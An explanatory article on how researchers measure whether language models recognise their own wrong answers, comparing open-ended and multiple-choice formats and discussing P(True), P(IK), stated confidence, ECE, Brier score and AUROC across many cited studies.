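# Detecting errors in open-ended language model answers: why it is harder than in multiple choice, and how calibration tests cope

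## How a model's awareness of its own errors is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. Some of what it writes is false, and the false parts usually read as fluently as the true ones. Self-monitoring is a model's ability to tell which of its answers, or parts of them, are wrong. To measure it, researchers take a confidence score from the model, a number that should rise with the chance that an answer is right, and compare it with whether the answer is right. Much of this work uses closed-answer tests, such as multiple choice or true/false, where the model picks from given options. In ordinary use, models mostly produce open-ended answers, which are written without options and can run from a single name to several pages. Comparing confidence with correctness is much harder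 for these answers, partly because both the model and the researcher have a harder task.

A multiple-choice version of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" might offer four options: (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth. The model only has to produce one letter. Its probabilities for the four letters, rescaled to add up to one, give its confidence in each option. The question also supplies three distractors (plausible wrong options) for the model to compare with the right answer. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, checks the letter against an answer key.

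If a model is asked for the capital of Australia without answer options, it might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra", or "Canberra, which took over from Sydney in 1927". The first two mean the same thing, but the model's probability is split between them. The third gives the right city and year but is wrong about Sydney, since parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927, and the grader has to decide how to score it. The model also can't compare Canberra with Sydney or Melbourne unless it comes up with those alternatives itself.

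*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that the company's largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities when the prompt listed lettered options (options given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time). The researchers thought it crucial that the model saw the options before choosing. They did not expect good calibration otherwise, because any answer has too many paraphrases and more specific versions, so that "Washington" competes with "George Washington, the first US president". They also expected it to help that each option's letter is a single token.

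Every calibration test needs an evaluation unit (the piece of text being judged), a correctness label (whether that unit is right or wrong), and a confidence score for the same unit. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that the score and label must refer to the same unit by deliberately breaking this rule. When they used the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer, measured in the prompt that had produced the model's answer, the score fell by 0.46 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

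In multiple choice, the unit to be graded is the chosen option, its label comes from the answer key, and the probability of the option's letter serves as the score. Open text supplies none of these ready-made, and even the unit has to be chosen. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of a model multiplying two matrices, where one entry of the result should be 135. If the answer is graded character by character, −130 earns partial credit even though the number is wrong. Grading the whole matrix as one unit has the opposite problem, because a single wrong entry makes the entire answer count as wrong. The paper uses the smallest piece that has a meaning of its own, which here is a single entry. Such pieces are obvious in a matrix, but in a paragraph of history somebody has to decide where one claim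 stops and the next begins.

Whether an answer is labeled correct also depends on the grading rule. Kim and Kang graded the same short answers under two rules. The lenient rule accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it, and the strict rule required an exact match. Accuracy was about eleven percentage points lower under the strict rule. Grader mistakes can also change the labels.

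### Four kinds of confidence score

The most direct score is token probability. If an answer consists of n tokens, and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ as it wrote, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The trouble is length. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9. A two-token answer then scores 0.81 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every step. The usual repair is to take the geometric mean, which gives the length-normalised score:

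(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

After this correction for length, both answers score 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the correction assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes roughly true. It also doesn't account for paraphrase. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, so neither wording looks very certain even though together they give the city a probability of 0.9.

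Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and measured their length-normalised probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered. Accuracy was mostly above the first figure and always below the second, so the same answers looked underconfident in the first context and overconfident in the second. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so no simple rescaling would reconcile the two sets of probabilities.

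Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when a prompt gives it a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct.

To get a stated percentage, the prompt asks the model for an answer and for a number expressing how likely it is to be right. This method is popular because it works on commercial models whose token probabilities outside researchers cannot see. However, the replies cluster on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, since replaced, gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also since replaced, favoured 95 and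 was right 85% of the time when it gave that number.

Dai and Wang have evidence that habits in choosing numbers play a large part in this clustering, though it could also reflect coarse but sincere self-assessment. When they changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five about 77% of the time, compared with near 20% if its scores were evenly spread. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' scores stayed bunched near the top instead of spreading over the new range. A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better than the standard one for every model. Their questions came from two multiple-choice tests and a set of school mathematics problems, so it is unclear how far the clustering extends to long free text.

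Stated percentages also change with wording in other ways. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompt formats and found a correlation of 0.126 between two of them, below the preset threshold of 0.60 for calling the score stable. Kim and Kang gave models a correct trivia answer in two accepted forms, and the models were 11 points more confident in the dataset's standard form than in the alternative. They were less than 6 points more confident in the standard form than in a plausible wrong answer, so the choice between two correct wordings affected confidence about twice as much as whether the answer was right.

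The last kind of score is agreement among repeated samples. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia twenty times, with some randomness in the sampling, and seventeen replies amount to "Canberra", the confidence is 0.85. Counting is trivial with lettered options, but with free text a person or program must first decide which replies give the same answer. More sampling also can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital will give that answer every time and receive a high confidence score.

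None of the four is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True). Stated percentages gave the lowest error when the scores were used to choose which answers to keep, but with only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance. The study found none of the three reliable enough to use alone in deciding when a model should abstain from answering.

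### Calibration and discrimination

Units, labels and scores can be used to measure two different things, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. For example, 80% of the answers that get 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Psychologists who study how people judge their own knowledge call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same term for language models.

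The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups, and in each group k compares the share of right answers with the average confidence. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers nₖ in each group:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The way answers are grouped by confidence is somewhat arbitrary, and this is a bigger problem when the model's confidence percentages cluster, because one or two groups hold almost all the answers and most of the others are nearly empty. When Dai and Wang computed the ECE of LLaMA-4-Maverick on the same data, it was 0.115 with groups of equal width and 0.078 with groups of equal size.

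The Brier score avoids groups altogether. It is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome zᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better, and the score responds to both calibration and discrimination.

The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In long answers, the comparison is between individual claims, and it matters whether the two claims come from the same answer or from different ones.

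These measures can give very different results for the same set of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Here are three ways it might assign confidence, with the resulting scores.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| 70% on right answers, 40% on wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.097 | 1 |
| 100% on right answers, 99% on wrong ones | 0.099 | 0.098 | 1 |

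The constant 90% has a perfect ECE because all the answers fall in one group, whose accuracy is exactly 90%. But it is useless for finding errors, since all 900 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, and a reader can't tell which ten answers to double-check. The model in the middle row is badly calibrated, because its 70% answers are always right and its 40% answers are always wrong. Yet anyone who rechecks everything below 50% will catch all ten errors without rechecking any right answers. The Brier score should reward this separation, but it is still slightly better for the constant model.

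The bottom row adapts an example from Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. Its discrimination is perfect, so a program could use a cutoff at 99.5% to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But a person reading "99%" beside a wrong answer would be badly misled, so calibration also matters, at least where people read the numbers. Self-monitoring, in the sense of knowing *which* answers are wrong, depends on discrimination, and a low ECE alone is weak evidence of that.

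Training can produce something close to the top row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied three open models that reason in writing before they answer. Fewer than 5% of the models' stated confidences were below one half, and confidence was high for wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers and a Brier-style penalty for misplaced confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted between a few frequently used values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

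ECE also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between closed-answer and open-ended tests. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.20 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.40 if it is right 60% of the time, even though it assigns confidence the same way in both cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive this for any constant overconfident score and show that the Brier score has the same bias. Across pairs of real models, larger gaps in accuracy also went with larger gaps in ECE, and the model with the better raw score often lost its lead once they held accuracy equal. Questions generally get harder without answer options, if only because a model can no longer pick the right one by luck. A rise in ECE from the closed format to the open one may therefore reflect only a fall in accuracy.

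Many researchers prefer AUROC, or report it alongside ECE, partly because it depends on how confidence scores rank answers, not on the scale of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because stated percentages tend to be too high and agreement between samples comes in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples, and neither defect affects the ranking as such, although coarse steps do produce ties.

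AUROC can also overstate how well a model recognizes its own errors. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that reflected only how hard each question was and ignored the answer. The score reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, a good result by the usual standards, even though it could not tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

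Some of what looks like awareness of error on ordinary tests is probably awareness that a question is hard. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model saved at different points in its training and selected the questions that one version got right and another got wrong. A question's difficulty cannot show which version is right, because both answered the same question. On the full set of quiz questions, one model's agreement score did about as well as a scorer trained on the versions being tested (AUROC 0.886 against 0.890), but on the selected questions it did worse (0.760 against 0.825). A model's awareness of difficulty still helps a reader decide what to check, but it is a cruder ability than spotting a mistake in a particular answer.

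These calculations assume that each unit has a clear label and a single score, and neither assumption is safe for open-ended answers. A right answer can be worded in many ways, which splits the model's probability among them and makes grading harder. An answer can also be partly correct, like the one about Canberra and Sydney, so that a single label misdescribes it. The model isn't shown any alternatives to compare its answer with. Graders are unreliable, and their errors are counted as the model's in every measure above. In longer text, later statements also depend on earlier mistakes. A model that has written that Sydney was the seat of government until 1927 may go on to describe parliament's move from Sydney, which is false but follows reasonably from the previous sentence.

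## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Researchers can turn an open-ended question into a closed one by asking the model whether its own answer is true. The model replies with a single token, so its probability is no longer split among many wordings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues arrived at this method, P(True), in July 2022 after trying several easier tests. Their four models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had not received the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. All four are far weaker than current models, but researchers still use and adapt the methods the team tried.

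### Judging answers that other people wrote

The team started from the finding that models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration got worse when the prompt listed the options but the model had to copy out its choice in full, so replying with a single letter seems to help too.

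Lettered options also make the task easier than open text, because a model can choose the most plausible option without judging whether any of them is right. It can do this, for example, when asked whether the first US president was Barack Obama, George Washington or Michael Jackson. The researchers tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many academic subjects. Where the last option had been the right one, the model now had to reject all the other options.

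Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and including twenty worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this. This is a bad sign for open-ended answers, where the only answer the model sees may be wrong, with no better one to compare it with.

The models did better when given one answer and asked whether it was true or false. The team tested this with the correct option and a random wrong option from each BIG-Bench question. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. But people had written these answers, and many of the wrong ones may have been easy to dismiss.

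### P(True) on the model's own answers

The researchers next had the models judge their own answers. The tasks included trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, missing words in stories (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems with written-out working (GSM8K) and short computer programs. The model sampled an answer, and the researchers then measured its P(True) for that answer.

Without examples in the prompt, the largest model's P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. The examples seem to have adjusted the model's probabilities without much improving its ranking of the answers. With examples, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general.

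Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model has difficulty judging its own answers because they lie near its "decision boundary", the line between answers it would accept and answers it would reject. A model mostly writes answers it would rate as plausible. If it can easily reject Perth as the capital of Australia, it will seldom write "Perth", so its errors tend to be ones it has trouble recognizing. The wrong options on an exam aren't filtered this way, because the model didn't write them.

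The team had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whichever model judged them. This fits the decision-boundary explanation, but it would also happen if small models made cruder mistakes. The researchers mentioned overconfidence as another possible explanation, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in their own answers than in a user's.

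Self-evaluation improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own answers as "brainstormed ideas" and the model had to judge one of them. For the third US president, the list might contain James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and the question might be whether Monroe is right. The list allows some of the comparison between answers that a multiple-choice question does. It helped a good deal on short answers and less on programs and written-out mathematics. One likely reason is that a repeated name is easy to spot in a list, while two correct programs can look quite different.

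### P(IK), an estimate made before answering

P(True) needs an answer to judge. The same paper introduced P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which a model gives after reading only the question. The researchers added a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the question into a number, and then trained the layer and the model together. To get the training target, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted the right ones:

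target P(IK) = right answers / 30

This target measures success, which can differ from knowledge. In an example the paper credits to the researcher Owain Evans, a model that has to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and still be right about 75% of the time.

P(IK) worked well and was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table gives the largest model's AUROC on five tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on all the tasks except GSM8K.

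| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The model trained on trivia transferred unevenly to other tasks. Its high figure for arithmetic may partly reflect how easy it is to see which questions are hard, since a product of two three-digit numbers looks harder than a sum of two single digits. On LAMBADA, the model gave low estimates to nearly everything, so its calibration was also very poor.

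P(IK) also responded to text supplied with the question. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added text.

### What later researchers did with the method

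*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a version of P(True) with the probability of the whole answer on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For Google's PaLM 2, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.398, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the P(True) version reached 0.738. For OpenAI's older GPT-3, the P(True) version reached only 0.485.

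The same team also turned each open question into a multiple-choice one, with four of the model's own samples as the options. PaLM 2's confidence in its choice barely predicted whether that choice was correct (AUROC 0.532), partly because it had to choose something even when all four samples were wrong. Adding "none of the above", and treating a low probability for that option as high confidence, raised AUROC to 0.726. The 2022 models had underused this option, but the two results are compatible because a model can choose an option too rarely and still give it more probability when it is correct.

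Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, found a similar benefit in eleven of twelve comparisons, but not the improvement with size that the Anthropic team had seen. GPT-4.1 answered about twice as many questions correctly as Ministral-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, yet the smaller model had the higher AUROC on two of the three question sets. Differences in training may have hidden an effect of size, because the models in this study came from several companies, while the 2022 models shared one training recipe.

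Training affects the scores. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked five open models whether their answers were correct and scored each answer by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On trivia, Qwen3-4B had a respectable AUROC of 0.829 but a high ECE of 0.255. Its scores were close to 0 or 1, whereas the 2022 models' scores were near 0.5.

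The researchers blame reinforcement learning, which pushes probability toward whichever response earns the most reward. Training the model further to imitate correct examples raised its AUROC on trivia to 0.908 and lowered its ECE to 0.050, while more reinforcement learning on the same data gave an AUROC of 0.869 and an ECE of 0.191. However, the training data covered the same tasks as the tests, and the earlier P(IK) results showed how much of such a gain can disappear on a new task.

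P(True) can also fail outright. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. One of them, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with P(True) but 0.812 when it stated its confidence as a percentage, so the poor result doesn't mean the model had no information about its errors.

P(IK) has received less attention. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses it as a baseline for models that read images, with a small classifier on top of an unchanged network. Other researchers ask the model for the estimate directly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The team removed unsuitable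 problems, leaving 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

The model was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them than at estimating the probabilities themselves, and its ranking had an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure, because there were only nine successes and some of them rested on related proofs. Still, the pattern resembles the one from 2022, in that the model had some idea which problems it could solve but a poor idea of how many.

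### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model could produce all of these results by recognizing questions that are hard for every model, without any information about its own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. On trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone got right, but only by about six percentage points.

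They also trained each model to predict the other's success. B's success was easier to predict when training started from B (AUROC 0.872) than when it started from A (0.846). The starting model made no difference when predicting A's success. The team called the results "mixed but encouraging".

Later tests with larger models were less encouraging. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's answers were correct, presumably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

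Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons of this kind can hide self-knowledge. Their three models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicts one model's success will mostly predict another's. They trained small classifiers on the models' hidden states (the numbers a network computes internally), then compared them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a classifier that read the model's own states did about 5% better than one that read another model's, but in mathematics it had no advantage.

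A network probably contains some information about what that particular model knows, but the model may not use it when asked. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models do, using 20 models from seven companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took problems from six sets and asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could solve a given problem.

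On factual questions, the models behaved much as if they shared one scale of question difficulty and each had its own cutoff for saying it could answer. Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs to test whether a model that said it could answer a question did better on it than one that said it couldn't. They measured this with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. On general-knowledge questions the average was 0.037, and even this disappeared among models of similar accuracy. This restriction matters because a strong model that usually says it can answer will tend to outperform a weak one that usually says it can't, even if their responses don't depend on the particular question.

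One set of mathematics problems was an apparent exception, where the effect averaged 0.072 and persisted under the restriction. But models trained to reason in writing had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. When the researchers compared these models only with each other, no significant effect remained.

The pooled answers of all the models often predicted a model's success better than the model's own answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the pooled answers had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for Haiku's own answers averaged over twenty attempts. For GPT-4o the two were nearly equal, at 0.751 for the pooled answers and 0.731 for its own.

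This is good evidence that a model's yes or no mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general. It is weaker evidence about what the models could report, because the pairwise test used a single yes or no for each question, which discards any finer gradation. Moran and Whiting also found that a crude classifier that counted features such as hedging words in a model's reasoning about its confidence matched or beat the model's own verdict on three of the six problem sets.

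*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence slightly reflects whether they know a particular fact. The models were generally more confident about famous subjects than obscure ones. For obscure subjects, they were slightly more confident about facts they had earlier got right, but this explained only about 2% of the variation.

Training may bring out more of a model's ability to judge what it knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know the answers to about 18% of the questions, but it answered 82% of those correctly. The team then trained small open models, rewarding them both for correct answers and for agreement between the two replies. These models became about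 as good as the commercial ones at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

As a check, one model learned invented facts before this training, which used only ordinary trivia. Afterwards, it was also better at identifying which of the invented facts it had learned. A general sense of which trivia questions are hard would probably not help much with invented facts, although some of them may have been easier to learn than others.

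What a model learns from such training depends on how familiar the questions are. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 when the untrained models stated a number. It was 0.73 after training, when the researchers read the estimate from an added output layer, as with P(IK). They then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

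consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is right. A model that gives Sydney 97% as the capital of Australia, and 1% each to Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

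On questions close to the training data, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, its correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from the model's training, confidence followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81), and the model was often highly confident about questions it reliably got wrong. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine.

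Yax and colleagues describe the first ability as third-person knowledge, because the model has learned its own track record on a topic much as an observer could. Consistency is closer to self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, since it reflects how strongly this particular model favors an answer. Consistency was also the signal that carried over to new subjects. But a model can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a fact, and the researchers suspect that the model itself may be unable to detect such errors. The model that is sure about Sydney would then give a high P(IK) before answering and a high P(True) afterwards.

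## The same questions with and without answer options

The most direct way to measure the effect of answer options is to ask a model the same question with and without them. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) did this with nine models and three question sets. It used 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, which are meant to be hard for strong models, 2,922 from FaVIQ, which is derived from questions people asked when looking for information, and 1,000 from TriviaQA.

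In the open format, each model wrote an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. In the closed format, it also saw the right answer and three distractors in random order, and was told that one of the four was right. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model and one of the nine tested, wrote the distractors and graded the answers.

Adding answer options raised GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA from 35% to 73% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.450 to 0.037. Chhikara based the experiment on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider other answers before deciding. If options affect models the same way, open-ended answers are hard to monitor partly because the model has no alternatives to compare them with.

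The TriviaQA results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o already answered 90% of these questions correctly without options. Adding options raised its accuracy to 96%, but its ECE got slightly worse, rising from 0.071 to 0.083. The ECE of GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, nearly doubled, from 0.025 to 0.048. Chhikara suggests that options inflate confidence on questions that are already easy.

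### What a lower ECE proves

Consider a model that states 78% confidence in every answer, whatever the question. If it gets 35% of the answers right, its ECE is 0.43. If it gets 73% right, its ECE is 0.05. These are close to GPT-4o's figures, yet the model detects no errors in either format, and its AUROC is 0.5 both times. Yang and colleagues give the general formulas for a model with accuracy a that puts the same confidence q on every answer:

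ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

The 78% model's Brier score also improves, from 0.41 to 0.20. A fall in ECE alone therefore can't show that a model has become better at monitoring its answers.

GPT-4o's stated confidence varied from answer to answer, but its average seems to have changed very little. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence. In other cases the sum is an upper limit on average confidence. The table gives this sum for five of the models on SimpleQA, with the open format first in each cell.

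| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
| Llama-3-70B | 13% → 56% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 89% → 80% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7% → 50% | 0.631 → 0.285 | 70% → 79% |

Across all nine models, accuracy rose by 38 to 45 percentage points, while the sum in the last column changed by at most about nine. The sum fell for six models, rose for two and stayed level for GPT-4-turbo. The sums are rough because they count declined answers as wrong, but they make a large change in confidence unlikely. If GPT-4o's average confidence had stayed at 80%, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered its ECE by 0.38, to about 0.07. The actual fall was 0.41.

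The same arithmetic applies to differences between kinds of question. Chhikara found that options reduced ECE most on questions about people and least on questions about places, and suggests that options help a model tell similar names apart. But options also raised accuracy more on questions about people, where GPT-4-turbo went from 18% to 78%, than on questions about places, where it went from 28% to 61%. Its accuracy and ECE add up to about 80% in all four cases.

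This also helps explain the odd result on TriviaQA. GPT-4o got 95.6% of those questions right with options, so if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 0.045. Overconfidence alone can't account for the 0.083 that Chhikara measured, so nearly half of it or more must come from answers in which the model was underconfident. Most likely, the options raised accuracy above the model's stated confidence, which hardly changed.

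The prompt's worked examples may have helped to set that level. They gave a confidence of 91 for Paris as the capital of France and 87 for Oregon as the state between Washington and California, with a note calling the 87 "maximum confidence". A model that copied these examples would state numbers in the eighties for almost every answer it treated as correct.

Much of the rise in accuracy requires no extra knowledge either. If GPT-4o again answered correctly the 35% of SimpleQA questions it got right in the open format, and guessed randomly among the four options on the rest, it would score 51%. Guessing could account for about 16 of the 38 points gained, and the other 22 would have to come from recognizing the right answer or ruling out distractors. With options, GPT-4o also got 137 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

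The models also almost never declined to answer when given options. Gemma 2, a small Google model, left a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered in the open format and under 2% with options. Some of the refusals in the open format probably reflected good self-monitoring, but the closed format gave no reason to refuse.

Yang and colleagues designed a correction for unequal accuracy to compare two models, but it would also suit this kind of experiment. It weights each answer so that the more accurate set has the same proportion of right and wrong answers as the other. To bring a run's accuracy down from 73% to 35%, it counts each right answer 0.48 times (35/73) and each wrong answer 2.41 times (65/27). For the model that always gives 78% confidence, the weighted ECE goes back up to 0.43 and the apparent benefit of options disappears. Chhikara reported neither a corrected ECE nor an AUROC,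 so the experiment doesn't show whether options helped the models detect their errors.

Those nine models are now old. In a newer comparison, Kim and Kang had five open models answer SciQ (a set of science questions) and part of MMLU both in free text and by letter, to study how much confidence scores depend on the prompt. In free text, across four question sets, changing the prompt before an answer shifted the difference in AUROC between stated confidence and token probability by 0.189 on average. With lettered options, the shift was 0.043.

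Most of the stability with multiple choice seems to come from the prompt's instruction rather than the answer options. The plain multiple-choice prompt included an instruction to reply with a letter only, whereas the plain open prompt had no instruction. When Kim and Kang started instead from an open prompt with an instruction to give only a short answer, the shift shrank to 0.050.

### The effect of lucky guesses

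Guessing distorts AUROC on closed-answer tests, although AUROC gives no credit to the model that always reports 78% confidence. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with four options each. It knows 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40, getting ten of those right, so it scores 70%. Suppose also that it can tell perfectly which answers it knows, and assigns 100% confidence to those and 25% to every guess.

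This model has an ECE of 0 because exactly a quarter of its guesses are right. But its AUROC is below 1, because the 10 lucky guesses have the same confidence as the 30 wrong answers. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The model ranks 1,800 of these correctly and ties on the other 300, which count half, so its AUROC is 1,950/2,100, or about 0.93. Better self-assessment could not raise this number, because the model has no information about which guesses will be lucky.

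If g is the share of all questions that the model gets right by luck, and a is its accuracy, the ceiling is:

highest AUROC = 1 − g / (2a)

The ceiling is lowest for weak models, which guess more often.

| Answers the model knows | Accuracy with four options | Highest AUROC with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 0.99 |

In open text, a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right. All three models, with accuracies of 20%, 60% and 90%, could get close to an AUROC of 1 on such questions.

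Psychologists have the same problem with human test-takers. In *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) examined the concern that guessing on multiple-choice tests distorts measures of how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and affects low and high scorers differently.

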